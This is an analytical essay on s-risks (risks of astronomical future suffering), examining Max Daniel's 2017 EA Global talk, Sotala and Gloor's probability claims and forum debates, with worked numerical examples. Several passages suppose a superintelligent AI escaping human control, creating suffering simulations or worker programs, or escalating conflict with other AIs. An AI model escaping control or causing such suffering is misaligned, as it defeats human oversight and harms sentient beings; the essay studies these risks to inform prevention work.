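In their abstract, Sotala and Gloor claim that s-risks are "risks of a comparable severity and probability as risks of extinction". In the paper itself, they argue for the weaker claim that several kinds of s-risk have a "reasonable probability". They do not estimate the probability of an s-risk or extinction. Sotala told the Future of Life Institute in 2018 that it was "impossible to really give any probability estimates" for s-risks, and that he knew of no formal comparison with extinction risks.

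No superintelligence has ever existed, so there are no past cases to count for extinction by AI either. The two probabilities can still be compared by asking what else would have to happen after an AI escaped control. If an uncontrolled AI would almost certainly kill everyone, extinction from this cause is about as likely as losing control. For the AI to cause an s-risk as well, programs must be able to suffer, the AI must have a use for programs that do, and it must create astronomical numbers of them. If each of these conditions has a probability of 50 per cent once the earlier ones are met, the chance of an s-risk is

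0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent

of the chance of extinction, which one could reasonably call comparable. If each has a probability of 10 per cent, it is only 0.1 per cent. S-risks that do not involve extinction, such as a near miss in which humans survive, would increase both figures.

The historical examples support only part of this argument. Slavery and factory farming show that people with power over others often let them suffer when it is profitable, but not that a computer program can suffer, and most of the ways AI could lead to s-risks depend on that possibility. Ben West, an effective altruist whose argument the paper discusses, also interprets factory farming more hopefully. He thinks that people are generally "not evil, just lazy", so they will stop using factory farms when growing meat from cells becomes cheaper.

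The answer also depends on how bad an outcome must be. Shulman had pointed out that even slightly benevolent civilisations might devote more resources to creating intense pleasure than to creating intense suffering. If they used 1 per cent of their resources for pleasure and 0.1 per cent for suffering, perhaps for extortion, pleasure would outweigh suffering by ten to one, provided both are equally easy to produce. But a thousandth of the resources of many galaxies could still produce far more suffering than Earth has ever seen. Sotala and Gloor accepted that Shulman's argument makes a future with more suffering than happiness less likely, but thought the possibility of deliberately created suffering makes astronomical amounts of suffering more likely.

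The claim of comparable probability is therefore fairly plausible for futures that contain astronomical suffering alongside greater happiness. It has much less support for futures that are worse than extinction by ordinary utilitarian standards, although only these would match extinction in severity. 80,000 Hours guessed that such futures were much less likely than extinction, but said this was hard to know because fewer than 50 people in the world were working specifically on reducing s-risks.

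## What did the 2017 talk mean by "the worst existential risks"?

Max Daniel's talk at Effective Altruism Global in Boston in early June 2017 was titled "S-risks: Why they are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them". By "worst" he meant that s-risks would affect the most beings and harm each of them most severely, not that they were the most likely existential risks or the best ones to work on. He spent much of the talk on this distinction.

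*Save the date for EA Global Boston and San Francisco* announced the conference for 2–4 June at the Harvard University Science Center. The organisers wanted it to push the boundaries of effective altruism and explore "how to think about speculative topics", so s-risks fitted in well. Daniel's session ran from 11:00 to 11:50, but the day is uncertain. Timelines dates the video to 18 June and the written notes to 20 June. The EA Forum's transcript is dated 2 June, as is a French translation, Daniel (2017), *Pourquoi les risques S sont les pires risques existentiels*. The transcript was almost certainly posted later than that, because it links to a video that came out two weeks afterwards. 2 June may be the day of the talk or just the first day of the conference. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists Daniel as giving the talk again in Berlin that November.

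The transcript records what Daniel said, with some mishearings (Bostrom appears as "Boston"). The notes are tidier and contain a few arguments missing from the transcript, but the institute edited them later.

### The story of Greta

Daniel opened with a story from the British television series *Black Mirror*, in which people can copy human minds into small computers. A man called Matt has the job of persuading the copies to work as digital butlers in their owners' homes. One copy, Greta, refuses, so Matt speeds up time for her. He waits a few seconds while she spends many months in solitary confinement.

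Daniel thought it "virtually certain" that this exact story would never come true, as with any future that people imagine in detail. In his notes, he adds that the story isn't even an s-risk. He used it to make two points: that a computer program might be able to suffer, and that someone can cause severe suffering without wanting it for its own sake, as Matt does when he only wants Greta to obey.

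The story also gives an idea of how much suffering computers could produce, though Daniel did not work this out. Suppose that Matt makes six months, or about 15.8 million seconds, go by in five seconds. Greta then lives about

15.8 million ÷ 5 ≈ 3.2 million

times faster than he does. If he left her running at that speed for a year, she would experience more than three million years of confinement. To turn the story into an s-risk, Daniel asked the audience to imagine a large population of such copies across the universe, all confined for the rest of their lives.

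### "Worst" by definition

Daniel then showed Bostrom's grid of scope and severity. He pointed out that some things are worse than a fatal car crash, such as being tortured for the rest of one's life with no chance of escape. His real-world example was factory farming, and he reminded the audience that the conference food was largely vegan.

Daniel put s-risks in the corner of the chart that Bostrom had left empty, where the harm is worse than death and could affect sentient beings throughout the universe. He explained that they were the worst existential risks because he was defining them to have "the largest possible scope and the largest possible severity".

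Taken literally, "largest possible" is stronger than the definition he went on to give, which requires only "severe" suffering on a cosmic scale. His standard for "severe" was the suffering of a battery hen, and suffering can easily be worse than that. "Largest possible" can therefore only refer to the corner of the grid where the last column meets the top row. That corner includes many very different outcomes, some far worse than others.

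The grid also leaves out anyone who benefits. Daniel's universe of one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness belongs in the worst corner, but many people would still prefer it to an empty universe. For them, an s-risk in that corner can be better than extinction.

In the 2013 paper with the finer grid, Bostrom measured the seriousness of a risk by its probability as well as its scope and severity, and suggested that probability could be a third axis. He wrote that risks become more serious towards the upper right of the grid "holding probability constant", and Daniel's title needs the same condition.

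### The argument Daniel rejected

Daniel made this point by presenting an argument he considered flawed: the best thing anyone can do is prevent the worst risks, s-risks are the worst risks, so the best thing anyone can do is prevent s-risks. He added in his notes that he was not accusing anyone of having argued this way.

The claim that s-risks are the worst risks is true by his definition, so he attacked the other premise. A risk can have the largest scope and severity and still be a poor choice for a donor if its probability, tractability or neglectedness is low. The following figures are only an illustration:

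| | S-risk | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if it happens | 1,000 units | 100 units |
| Probability | 0.1% | 10% |
| Share of the risk that a donation removes | 1% | 1% |
| Expected harm prevented | 0.01 units | 0.1 units |

The s-risk is ten times as bad, but the donation does ten times as much good if spent on preventing extinction. Neglectedness could reverse this. If so few people worked on s-risks that the same donation removed 20 per cent of the risk, it would prevent 0.2 units of harm, twice as much as if spent on preventing extinction.

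Some people might accept the premise because they think preventing the worst outcomes has special moral importance. In the transcript, Daniel mentions "some kind of maximum principle", which is almost certainly a mishearing of "maximin". The maximin rule is to choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Bostrom had already rejected it as a guide to existential risk because it would imply that everyone ought to "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". Nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, so extinction is a possible result of every action, and following maximin would then mean doing whatever is best if extinction is imminent.

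Maximin has a similar problem with s-risks. If no available action can rule them out, every action could have the same terrible result, and the rule gives no reason to make that result less likely. Daniel did not discuss such principles in detail. He granted that a person's values can provide strong or even decisive reasons to focus on s-risks, but doubted that values alone were enough to support the argument. If s-risks had a probability of zero, trying to prevent them would make no sense on any view.

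He told the audience only that the premise was "not clearly true", though he wrote in the notes that it was false for nearly any set of values.

The title is therefore defensible but easy to misread. An effective altruist deciding where to give money will naturally take "the worst existential risks" to mean the ones to tackle first. Daniel concluded only that s-risks "warrant at least some attention", and he did not expect to have persuaded everyone in the room to focus on them. The promise to explain "how to prevent them" was also somewhat overstated, since he admitted that nobody had yet found a "silver bullet".

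### "Not much more unlikely"

Daniel's main claim about probability was that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than human extinction caused by superintelligent AI. He chose this comparison because some effective altruists already took that kind of extinction seriously. He gave no probability for either, so it is unclear whether his claim would allow s-risks to be ten times less likely, or even a thousand times.

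He began with the reaction that the idea is absurd because humans cannot even travel to Mars yet, which had been his own reaction at first. But psychologists have found that people often judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, so they tend to underestimate the probability of things that have never happened. This is a good argument against dismissing s-risks on instinct, though it does not show that they are likely.

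He then named two technologies that could make s-risks possible, artificial sentience and superintelligent AI. He asserted that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow for artificial sentience in principle. He also cited a roadmap for whole brain emulation, presumably the 2008 one by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, as a reason to think it might be feasible. Whole brain emulation means copying a brain in enough detail to build a working computer simulation of it. For superintelligent AI, he simply referred the audience to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and added that such an AI could presumably make space colonisation possible.

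Daniel concluded that people can worry about s-risks without assuming any technology beyond what the AI risk community was already considering. This is true, but it doesn't show that the two risks are about equally likely, because most of the s-risks in the talk also require programs that can suffer.

The transcript partly allows for this, because Daniel says in it that worries about s-risks need a "few additional assumptions". He went further in the notes, writing that if somebody worries about existential risk from AI but not about s-risks, "the burden of proof is on them". He gave no separate argument for this, and a sceptic could reply that the extra assumptions make s-risks less likely. One reader of the talk on LessWrong guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than existential risks. Later in 2017, Sotala and Gloor wrote that s-risks and extinction risks were of "comparable"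 probability.

### Accident, conflict and evil intent

Daniel thought that evil intent was "only a tiny part" of the problem, because s-risks could also arise by accident or through conflict. He agreed that anyone was very unlikely to create vast suffering on purpose. A listener who accepts that the technology is possible might still doubt s-risks for that reason, since a universe full of suffering is such a specific outcome that perhaps it would happen only if somebody aimed for it.

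His new example of an accident was a "voiceless" first generation of sentient programs. The first artificial minds that can suffer might be more like animals than like people. They would be unable to say they were in pain, and their makers might create huge numbers of them without noticing that they suffer. His other example was the paperclip maximiser, which does not aim to cause suffering but might run simulations or create worker programs that suffer, because these are useful for its goal.

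With conflict, he had in mind what economists call negative-sum behaviour, in which the losses are greater than the gains. Suppose that two AIs are competing for resources, and each can hold back or escalate in a way that causes great suffering. Both dislike suffering, and the made-up scores below already take that into account. A's score comes first in each cell:

| | B holds back | B escalates |
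|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **A escalates** | 8, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 8 by escalating and 5 by holding back. If B escalates, A gets 1 by escalating and 0 by holding back. A does better by escalating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 1 each, although they could have had 5 each without the suffering. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which agents can sometimes escape if they can make binding agreements or expect to meet again. Daniel's point was only that vast suffering can happen without anybody valuing it.

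He offered wars and factory farming as evidence that evil intent is a tiny part of the danger from future technology. Most countries that go to war want territory or security, not bloodshed for its own sake, and most people who buy factory-farmed meat do not want animals to suffer. These are good examples of great suffering without sadism, but they don't show how small a part evil intent will play in the future, so his claim remained an assertion.

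Daniel also used "evil intent" narrowly. Matt isolates Greta on purpose, but Daniel did not count this as evil intent because her suffering is only a means to an end. By the same standard, a ruler who tortures prisoners to frighten everyone else into obedience has no evil intent, so a good deal of deliberate cruelty falls under conflict.

Even in the narrow sense, intent could matter more than accidents despite being less likely. If an agent that wanted suffering were 100 times less likely than an accident but would cause 1,000 times as much suffering, the agent would account for ten times as much expected suffering. The institute's researchers later paid more attention to this possibility. In November 2019, Althaus gave a workshop talk on reducing risks from malevolent people who have enhanced themselves with technology. DiGiovanni's introductory guide also warns that some s-risks might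 be intentional, and compares them to the systematic cruelty of past dictators.

### Why Daniel rejected the comparison with Pascal's wager

Daniel wrote in his notes that if listeners remembered only one thing about the probability of s-risks, it should be that "This is not Pascal's wager!" The passage does not appear in the transcript. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, considered the argument that people should obey God's commands, however unlikely they think God's existence is, because hell would be so terrible. The argument for working on s-risks can sound very similar, with a universe of suffering in place of hell.

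Daniel answered that the wager relies on one ancient collection of books, and that nothing makes its version of hell more probable than many competing versions. People who worry about s-risks, he argued, instead start from the best scientific theories and general knowledge of the world, and estimate how likely various futures are. The estimates will be very uncertain, but this sort of reasoning "could in principle" show that the probability of an s-risk is not negligible.

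"In principle" matters here because Daniel did not carry out the reasoning or give a result, so his reply depends on the earlier comparison with extinction. If the chance of extinction from AI is 5 per cent and s-risks are a tenth as likely, their probability is 0.5 per cent, or 1 in 200. People buy insurance against less likely events, and this isn't usually considered a Pascal's wager. The accusation would be much fairer if the probability were one in a trillion, even if the reasoning behind that figure were scientific.

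Part of the objection also applies to existential risk in general. Bostrom had calculated that reducing it by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could be worth vastly more than saving a billion lives, and he acknowledged in a note that problems with "extremely small chances" were unresolved. Daniel did not rely on numbers like these, but he did not consider that trying to prevent one s-risk might make another more likely, as Gloor had warned in 2016 about some AI safety research. If nobody can tell which effect is larger, an altruist is in much the same position as a person choosing between competing religions.

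### Why he favoured work on AI

Daniel claimed only that reducing s-risks was "at least minimally tractable", arguing that people were already doing it. Some technical safety research makes it less likely that AI goes wrong in any way, including ways that cause suffering. Some policy work makes it less likely that several powerful AIs will compete with one another. He added, in the talk but not in the notes, that persuading people to care about artificial minds might help too.

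Daniel gave two deliberately simple examples of work aimed at s-risks in particular. In the talk, he imagined researchers making sure that an AI that escaped control would at least not create sentient simulations or programs. In the notes, the example is an AI that shuts itself down after 1,000 years. This would do little to prevent extinction, since an AI could kill everyone long before then, but Daniel wrote that it would prevent "long-lasting" s-risks, though shorter ones could still happen.

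Daniel also expected potential donors to find the subject too weird. He replied that ten years earlier people had ridiculed worries about superintelligent AI or confused them with *The Terminator*, and now Bill Gates was recommending Bostrom's book on its cover. This is only one encouraging example, which Daniel chose because it was a success, and many strange causes presumably remain obscure.

His practical conclusion was that AI matters much more for s-risks than asteroids or pandemics do. If an asteroid or a disease killed everyone, the future would probably be empty, which is terrible but not full of suffering. If AI goes wrong, it could leave a universe that is much worse than empty. People who had never considered s-risks should therefore give AI more weight relative to other existential risks than they did before. This is one of the better-supported claims in the talk, because it requires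 only that AI is more likely than asteroids or disease to cause s-risks, regardless of how likely s-risks are compared with extinction.

On disaster shelters and the prevention of pandemics, the notes are noticeably milder than the 2016 essay. Daniel wrote that such work may make extinction less likely but does not, to a first approximation, change what happens if humans survive. He left out an awkward implication that Althaus and Gloor had discussed. Suppose that 2 per cent of the futures in which humanity survives contain an s-risk, and that better medicine raises the chance of survival from 80 to 90 per cent. The overall chance of such a future then rises from

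0.80 × 0.02 = 1.6 per cent

to

0.90 × 0.02 = 1.8 per cent.

Most people would gladly accept that increase in return for a much better chance of survival, but someone with a strongly suffering-focused view might not.

### Questions about artificial minds

After the talk, the moderator asked whether there could be s-risks that did not involve AI or copied brains. Daniel replied that the most plausible scenarios did involve artificial sentience, partly because large numbers of artificial minds would presumably be very easy to create. He also thought that the very worst outcomes probably contained most of the expected suffering, just as the worst wars and epidemics account for most of the deaths from such events. For example, if 99 wars killed 10,000 people each and one killed 50 million, that one would account for 98 per cent of the deaths.

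He could also imagine a messier future in which AI improves more gradually and many groups control it. Some new technology might then cause suffering on a smaller scale, much as factory farming does, because people pursue profit and do not care enough about the consequences.

Daniel also addressed why anyone should care about a brain made of silicon, using a well-known thought experiment. If one neuron in your brain were replaced with a chip that did the same job, you would hardly seem less sentient. If the rest were then replaced one at a time, your whole brain would eventually be a computer, but it is hard to name a point at which other people should stop caring about you.

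The argument has some force, but a gradual change with no clear boundary can still be a real change, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. The argument also assumes that a chip that does a neuron's job preserves everything that matters for experience, which sceptics doubt. Even if it succeeds, it covers only programs that work like a human brain. The voiceless minds and worker programs in Daniel's accidents might be much simpler, and the thought experiment does not show that they could suffer.

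The moderator then asked why a superintelligence would create minds that suffer when it could create minds that feel nothing. Daniel's answer was close to the institute's argument about suffering subroutines. He said that many successful AI systems already learn by trial and error from a signal of how well they are doing, and that more sentient future systems might still learn this way. He did not think existing systems suffered much. He also noted that people who cannot feel pain have great difficulty avoiding injury. This does not show that a warning has to hurt, because those people lack the warning as well as the suffering.

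### Beings who would rather exist

Several people in the audience asked whether preventing an s-risk would mean choosing on behalf of beings who suffer but still prefer to exist. There are practical reasons to respect such a preference, and Daniel also expected different ethical views to agree to some extent on how to treat it. To support his view that suffering can be worse than not existing, he asked the audience to choose between an hour of torture and an hour of dreamless sleep.

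Almost everybody would choose the sleep, which suggests that an hour without experience can be better than an hour of agony. But a sleeper wakes up and goes on with their life, while the beings in the question would have no life to return to. Many people might endure an hour of torture if the alternative were never to wake up. The comparison therefore supports Daniel's view about single experiences better than it answers the question about whole lives.

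The last question in the published transcript was what to do if somebody builds a superintelligent AI before people have settled such moral questions. Daniel called this question very important, because he thought it fairly likely that people would not agree in much detail. The transcript ends before he explains what they should do in that case.

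## How did the first readers respond?

The first long public argument about s-risks took place on LessWrong, where Sotala's June 2017 post of Daniel's talk drew 106 comments. An earlier link to the 2016 essay had drawn four. Two smaller discussions followed on the EA Forum that year, one under a criticism of the institute's view of consciousness and one under a list of frequently asked questions.

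The number of comments is a poor measure of approval. A few people wrote many of them, and Althaus, Daniel, Gloor, Sotala and Tomasik all took part. Most forum readers never comment, and anyone who found the subject ridiculous could leave without replying. The site's regulars also already took superintelligent AI seriously, unlike most people in 2017. The discussion is therefore fairly good evidence of which objections well-informed readers raised and how the institute's staff answered them, but not of how common any opinion was, even among effective altruists.

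### Should everyone work on s-risks?

The user cousin_it called the talk the most important thing they had read on the site in a long time. They reasoned that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than an existential risk without being a million times less likely. They asked for counterarguments: "Why shouldn't we all focus on s-risk from now on?"

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied with two guesses. He thought s-risks were about 100 times less probable than existential risks, and that the available ways of reducing them were perhaps 10 times less effective. For work on s-risks to do as much good, an s-risk would then have to be

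100 × 10 = 1,000

times as bad. Christiano agreed that people who really believed in a ratio of a million to one should worry mostly about s-risks, since by his figures their efforts would do 1,000 times as much good there. But he did not believe in the ratio.

One of Christiano's reasons was mathematical. Someone who is unsure how bad two outcomes are can calculate the ratio in each possible case and average the ratios, or average the badness of each outcome and then divide. He said that only the second figure matters for the decision, and the two can differ greatly.

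Suppose that a universe full of intense suffering is a million units bad. The badness of extinction depends on how good a future it destroys. Christiano put the chance that good experiences can be as cheap to produce as bad ones at more than 25 per cent. The table takes exactly 25 per cent, and the other figures are only an illustration:

| | Chance | Badness of s-risk | Badness of extinction | Ratio |
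|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good is as cheap as bad | 25% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Good is far more expensive | 75% | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The average of the two ratios is about 750,000. But the average badness of extinction is

0.25 × 1,000,000 + 0.75 × 1 ≈ 250,000

so the s-risk is only about 4 times as bad in expectation. A donor wants to prevent as many units of harm as possible, so 4 is the right figure, and it is far below 1,000. In this example the s-risk is 1,000 times as bad only if the chance in the first row falls to about 0.1 per cent.

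The calculation works because both rows use the same unit. That is reasonable when people are unsure about facts, such as what technology can do, but much harder to justify when they are unsure about values, because a theory on which only suffering counts and a theory that also values bliss share no natural unit. If extinction counts as 1 unit in both rows, the answer goes back to 750,000. Christiano referred readers to an essay by Tomasik on this difficulty, so the warning against the million-to-one argument came partly from one of the institute's own founders. Cousin_it was largely unpersuaded by the essay, which they thought was mostly about whether insects or quarks can suffer, and felt less uncertain about large amounts of human suffering.

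Christiano also doubted most of the scenarios in the talk. He thought even a negative utilitarian should care only about "optimized" suffering, which somebody produces deliberately and efficiently. If optimized suffering is a million times as intense as accidental suffering but 1,000 times less likely, it still accounts for 1,000 times as much expected suffering. The only scenarios that made much sense to him were conflict and causes nobody had yet identified.

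### Is pain easier to produce than anything people value?

Cousin_it pictured the superintelligences that humans might build as points on a landscape. Most lie on a flat plain, where the AI simply kills everyone. A tall, thin peak in the middle represents the AI that does what people want. A pit surrounds the peak, "astronomically deeper" than the peak is high, and contains AIs that are almost right. On this view, anyone who thinks humanity is more likely to end up in the pit than on the peak should prefer the plain.

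The picture closely resembles the institute's "near miss", but cousin_it gave their own reason for the depth of the pit, which was that pain alone is enough to make a future terrible, while a good future needs much more than pleasure.

Althaus liked the picture and supported it with the essay's point that a very good future requires many things to go right, while one thing going wrong, such as sadistic programmers, a botched AI or a totalitarian government, is enough for a terrible one. He thought it was no coincidence that even an untalented novelist can write a convincing dystopia but hardly anyone can describe a utopia in detail.

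Wei Dai, who often wrote about decision theory and ethics on the site, spotted a gap in cousin_it's reasoning, because something can be easier to achieve without more of it being possible. The things people value may be complicated to design but take very little extra matter or energy once designed. Althaus's argument, if it works, is a reason to think that terrible futures are more probable relative to good ones, but not that the worst future is a million times as bad as the best one is good.

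Shulman, whose 2012 post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* had started this line of argument, defended it in the thread. The post called the two extremes "hedonium" and "dolorium". The EA Forum's *Hedonium* defines hedonium as the universe's resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and dolorium is the same for pain.

Cousin_it told Shulman that they would strongly object to creating one box of pleasure and one box of pain, even if both used the same resources. Shulman suspected that people who say this are comparing torture with fairly mild enjoyment. He argued that they put up with a great deal of pain in their own lives for money, love or children. He had already pointed out that even mice will cross an electrified floor to reach a tastier treat.

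Shulman conceded that with present technology it takes fewer resources to torture someone than to make them equally happy, and he attributed this to evolution. Animals don't seek ways to increase their own pain, so there was no selection pressure to make those ways hard to find. They do seek shortcuts to pleasure, many of which evolution has limited. Food tastes less good on a full stomach, play becomes boring, and populations that have alcohol gradually evolve resistance to it. Engineers with fine control over a nervous system, or over a digital copy of one, could remove these limits, and Shulman thought they could then create pleasures for which people would accept an equal duration of the worst pain.

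Cousin_it then accepted that engineers could build minds that feel pleasure as strongly as pain, but asked whether humans would want to hand the universe over to them. If people gave such alien pleasures less weight, cousin_it argued, the old imbalance between pleasure and pain would return. Shulman compared this to the case of a person born deaf, whose inexperience of music does not make it worthless. Shulman added that cousin_it gave torture full weight, presumably without having experienced it. Cousin_it still worried that a series of small, seemingly harmless changes to their values might turn them into a paperclip maximiser.

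Christiano also argued that animals usually want to go on living even when their lives contain a lot of pain. Advocates of suffering-focused ethics tend to dismiss this desire as a product of evolution. But evolution also produced the horror of intense pain, so in Christiano's view the same argument should count against both as evidence.

Shulman had the stronger argument about what technology could do, but Althaus's claim was about what is likely to happen, and it could also be true. People who want hedonium and know how to make it can produce as much of it as others can produce dolorium, but an AI that makes minds carelessly will not necessarily produce equal amounts of the two. The question about the boxes is a moral one, so cousin_it could accept all of Shulman's predictions and still refuse.

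The argument continued outside the thread on 7 August, when Knutsson published his reply to Shulman's five-year-old post, disputing its claims about energy and intensity. The Center for Reducing Suffering later questioned whether the best pleasure and the worst suffering could be equally intense. If people chiefly want to be rid of unmet needs, then perfect contentment is the best possible state, and there is no greater pleasure to match torture.

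Gloor, who co-wrote the original essay, did not find the energy argument convincing either. But he accepted that for people who did, existential risks were probably still more important than s-risks, because more futures would be optimised for good outcomes than for bad ones. He expected most of the suffering in cousin_it's pit to be accidental, and therefore much less intense than it could be. cousin_it, the keenest convert in the thread, went further than Gloor, who agreed with the conclusion only for people who care much more about reducing suffering than about promoting happiness.

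### How close is a good AI to a terrible one?

Some readers doubted that anyone would cause astronomical suffering by accident. One thought that an AI project would have to get about 90 per cent of the way to success and then go badly wrong. Researchers had made so little progress that extinction seemed much more likely to this reader, who added that an AI would need a detailed understanding of people to make them as miserable as possible.

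Another reader replied that this is true only of the maximum amount of suffering. He said that to cause an astronomical amount, it is enough to fill a lot of space with people in bad conditions and stop them from leaving. He suggested imagining an "immortal Pol Pot with space travel".

Readers also disputed what "almost right" means. A user called Lumifer objected that hell is the opposite of what people want, not close to it, and that someone who asks for chocolate ice cream might get strawberry by mistake but is unlikely to get chilli extract. Another user pointed out that a single minus sign can make a computer program minimise a value instead of maximising it. A third compared driving to a shop with driving into its wall, which is nearly the same drive but has a very different result. Both comparisons show that a small error can have an awful result, but not how often it would. Cousin_it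 merely supposed a 1 per cent chance, and suggested that even then one hellscape might cancel out a hundred good universes.

A reader called tristanm gave a different reason to doubt Daniel's claim about probability. To tristanm, conflict seemed the most plausible cause of an s-risk, because it causes so much suffering today, but a superintelligence would probably take over quickly and have nobody left to fight. Sotala replied that humans are superintelligent compared with chimpanzees and have still ended up with many competing powers. Tristanm stood by the prediction, because an AI that rapidly improved itself would be likely to end up without rivals.

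### Leaving moral questions open

Wei Dai thought it was too early to choose between preventing suffering and preserving a future. He wanted civilisation to survive until people understood ethics and decision theory much better, and then to act on what they had learned. If humanity's survival made things worse, he argued, a well-designed superintelligence could work that out and respond. He also asked why, if it would be too late to do anything by then, it was not too late already.

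Christiano thought that even modest moral uncertainty could justify waiting, but not for somebody already committed to a suffering-focused view. A simple example shows why. Suppose that extinction counts as zero, and that if humanity survives there is a 90 per cent chance of a wise government that causes no suffering and a 10 per cent chance of a cruel one that causes 20 units and that nobody can remove. Waiting then costs 2 units of suffering on average. But Dai also hoped that a wise civilisation would prevent suffering elsewhere in the universe. If it prevented 5 units, the expected balance would be

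0.90 × 5 − 0.10 × 20 = 2.5

in favour of survival. So even a person who cares only about suffering needs to know whether compassionate civilisations reduce it overall.

Christiano was unsure whether civilisations that hate suffering reduce s-risks on balance. They may prevent suffering, but they also give others a reason to threaten it. He first guessed that mature ones do reduce s-risks, though he said he had not thought about it much. Later in the thread he wrote that almost all s-risks arise because such civilisations exist.

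Gloor noticed that each side's advice served its own interests. People with suffering-focused values gain if others make up their minds about population ethics soon, while people who expect good futures to outweigh bad ones gain if everyone postpones the question and works on safe AI in the meantime. He granted that postponing was better for cooperation, since people with different values can all work on safe AI.

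Christiano did not think much of the existing ways to reduce s-risks. The best he could think of was making civilisation less vulnerable to extortion, which seemed to him less urgent than aligning AI. But he thought studying s-risks was worth some resources even for people with ordinary views about happiness, and he proposed a bargain. If those people did some of that work, suffering-focused altruists would have less reason to spend their time spreading their values, which he regarded as harmful to everyone else's. In return, the altruists would do less that "tends to lead to the destruction of the world". Sotala accepted the bargain and agreed not to destroy the world, adding a smiley.

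### Was any of it new?

The excitement puzzled a user called komponisto, who had thought s-risks were already part of the site's conventional wisdom. To komponisto, it was like hearing people talk as though nobody had worried about AI before Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*.

Sotala remembered things very differently. He recalled the conventional wisdom being that if AI went wrong, everybody would probably die, or failing that, live in a future that offended their values even if it made them very happy. An idea about an AI that punishes people had once caused a notorious scandal on the site, but most users had refused to discuss it, and nobody had concluded that such risks deserved their own research. Wei Dai pointed to discussions from 2012 onwards and asked cousin_it, "Didn't you realize this yourself back in 2012?" Cousin_it replied that they had not understood then how far the badness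 of a bad outcome could exceed the goodness of a good one.

Komponisto argued that decision theory, which many people on the site studied, already covers such risks. A user called AlexMennen disagreed, because decision theory deals with an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, and it works the same way whether B is ordinary life and C is death, or B is death and C is torture. Someone can therefore study it for years without asking how likely torture is. Komponisto granted that concluding that the worst outcomes need their own strategies might take an extra assumption. Sotala considered that conclusion one of the talk's main contributions, which seems right. The scenarios were old, as Althaus and others pointed out, but the site's users had not taken for granted that there should be a separate field of work on them.

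One reader on the EA Forum had similarly always regarded s-risks as part of the late-1990s discussions on Extropians, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. When asked for details, the reader recalled discussions of grey goo, pandemics and hostile aliens, and thought that most of the concern had been about being wiped out or values drifting.

One LessWrong reader thought the talk drew such a strong response, even though the idea was old, because many people had not known how bad these outcomes could be and earlier articles had obscured the point with words like "computronium". The reader also credited the name, writing, "S-risks is a catchy name, especially if you already know x-risks." The reader knew that the term had appeared before, but not in the title of an article. But the October 2016 link had "S-Risks" in its title and attracted little interest, so the name can't be the whole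 explanation. Cousin_it had also seen similar articles before and could say only that this was the first one that "shook" them.

### Complaints about the presentation

Another reader had scrolled a long way to find out what an s-risk was and had lost interest by then, mainly because the talk began with a television plot. Tomasik pointed out that the first sentence under the title slide explains the term as "risks of severe suffering in the far future". Daniel thanked the reader and added a paragraph defining the term to the top of the notes.

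Daniel's statement in the notes that s-risks are "roughly as severe as factory farming" drew more objections. One reader quoted it and added only the word "facepalm". Tomasik explained that the sentence continues "but with an even larger scope", and that "severe" here refers to how badly each individual fares. Another reader thought the claim lacked evidence even in this sense, since some hells are worse than others.

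The line sounded like a joke that lists jaywalking alongside arson and murder to people who do not share effective altruists' concern for farm animals. Gloor replied that many people who eat meat also think factory farming is terrible, probably more than half the population. Lumifer considered factory farming an efficient way to produce a lot of food cheaply and called the line "a direct ticket to the loony bin". Lumifer also thought that most people's disapproval was for show, though neither commenter cited a survey.

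The comparison to factory farming was risky because it was meant to convey how horrifying s-risks would be, and many listeners did not find factory farming horrifying. The institute's successor still uses the example, but in the introductory guide DiGiovanni presents it as a precedent for how quickly suffering can grow, with the number of land animals killed for meat rising to about 70 billion a year by 2020. Readers can accept that as an example of scale without deciding exactly how bad a hen's life is.

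### Baumann's FAQ and the pinpricks

Later in 2017 Tobias Baumann, who was in close contact with the institute but did not work for it, posted an FAQ about s-risks on the EA Forum. He tried to answer objections that the talk had hardly dealt with. One was that future generations will know more and can deal with s-risks themselves. Baumann agreed that they will know more, but argued that society might by then be on a course nobody can change, and that they might not care enough to try. He added that they would also benefit from research people do now.

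Another objection was that the future will probably be good anyway. Baumann answered that if it will be good whatever happens, people who want to reduce suffering have little to do, so they should focus on the possibility that it will be bad. This is sensible advice for choosing between projects, but it doesn't make bad futures more probable. Someone comparing s-risks with other causes still has to account for the chance that the work will prove unnecessary.

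He also drew up a table of s-risks and existential risks. His example of an s-risk that is not an existential risk was a thriving civilisation that relies on suffering subroutines.

In the comments, a reader suggested measuring suffering as a share of the population, since the total naturally grows as the population does. A second commenter argued against averages with an example. If 1,000 people are being tortured at an intensity of 100, adding another 1,000 who suffer at an intensity of 90 lowers the average to 95, so by that measure the world has improved. The total rises from 100,000 to 190,000, which fits the common-sense view that the world has become worse.

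This commenter then turned to the view that only suffering counts, with an argument credited to Shulman. It compares three worlds:

| World | Total happiness minus suffering | Suffering alone |
|---|---|---|
| A: 7 billion people suffer horrendous torture | Worst | Second |
| B: a vast population lives in lifelong bliss, apart from one pinprick each | Best | Worst |
| C: nobody exists | Second | Best |

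The population of B is TREE(4), a number far too large to write out, but the argument also works with a much smaller one. If a life of torture is as bad as a trillion pinpricks, world A contains as much suffering as 7 × 10²¹ pinpricks, and B contains more if its population is any larger than that. Someone who simply adds up suffering must then prefer the torture of 7 billion people to B, a conclusion the commenter thought plainly crazy.

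The commenter admitted that ordinary utilitarianism has a similar problem, since it implies that torturing 7 billion people could be justified by enough other lives that are barely worth living. But the commenter thought that ignoring happiness makes the problem worse, because nearly everyone accepts some suffering in return for good experiences.

This is a serious objection to the strictest form of negative utilitarianism. It does not affect the view that only suffering above some threshold cannot be outweighed, because on that view no number of pinpricks adds up to torture. It also does not count against concern about s-risks as Daniel had defined them, because a pinprick is not severe suffering. But it applies to the 2016 definition that Baumann quoted in the FAQ, under which world B contains enough suffering for an s-risk.

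### Johnson's criticism

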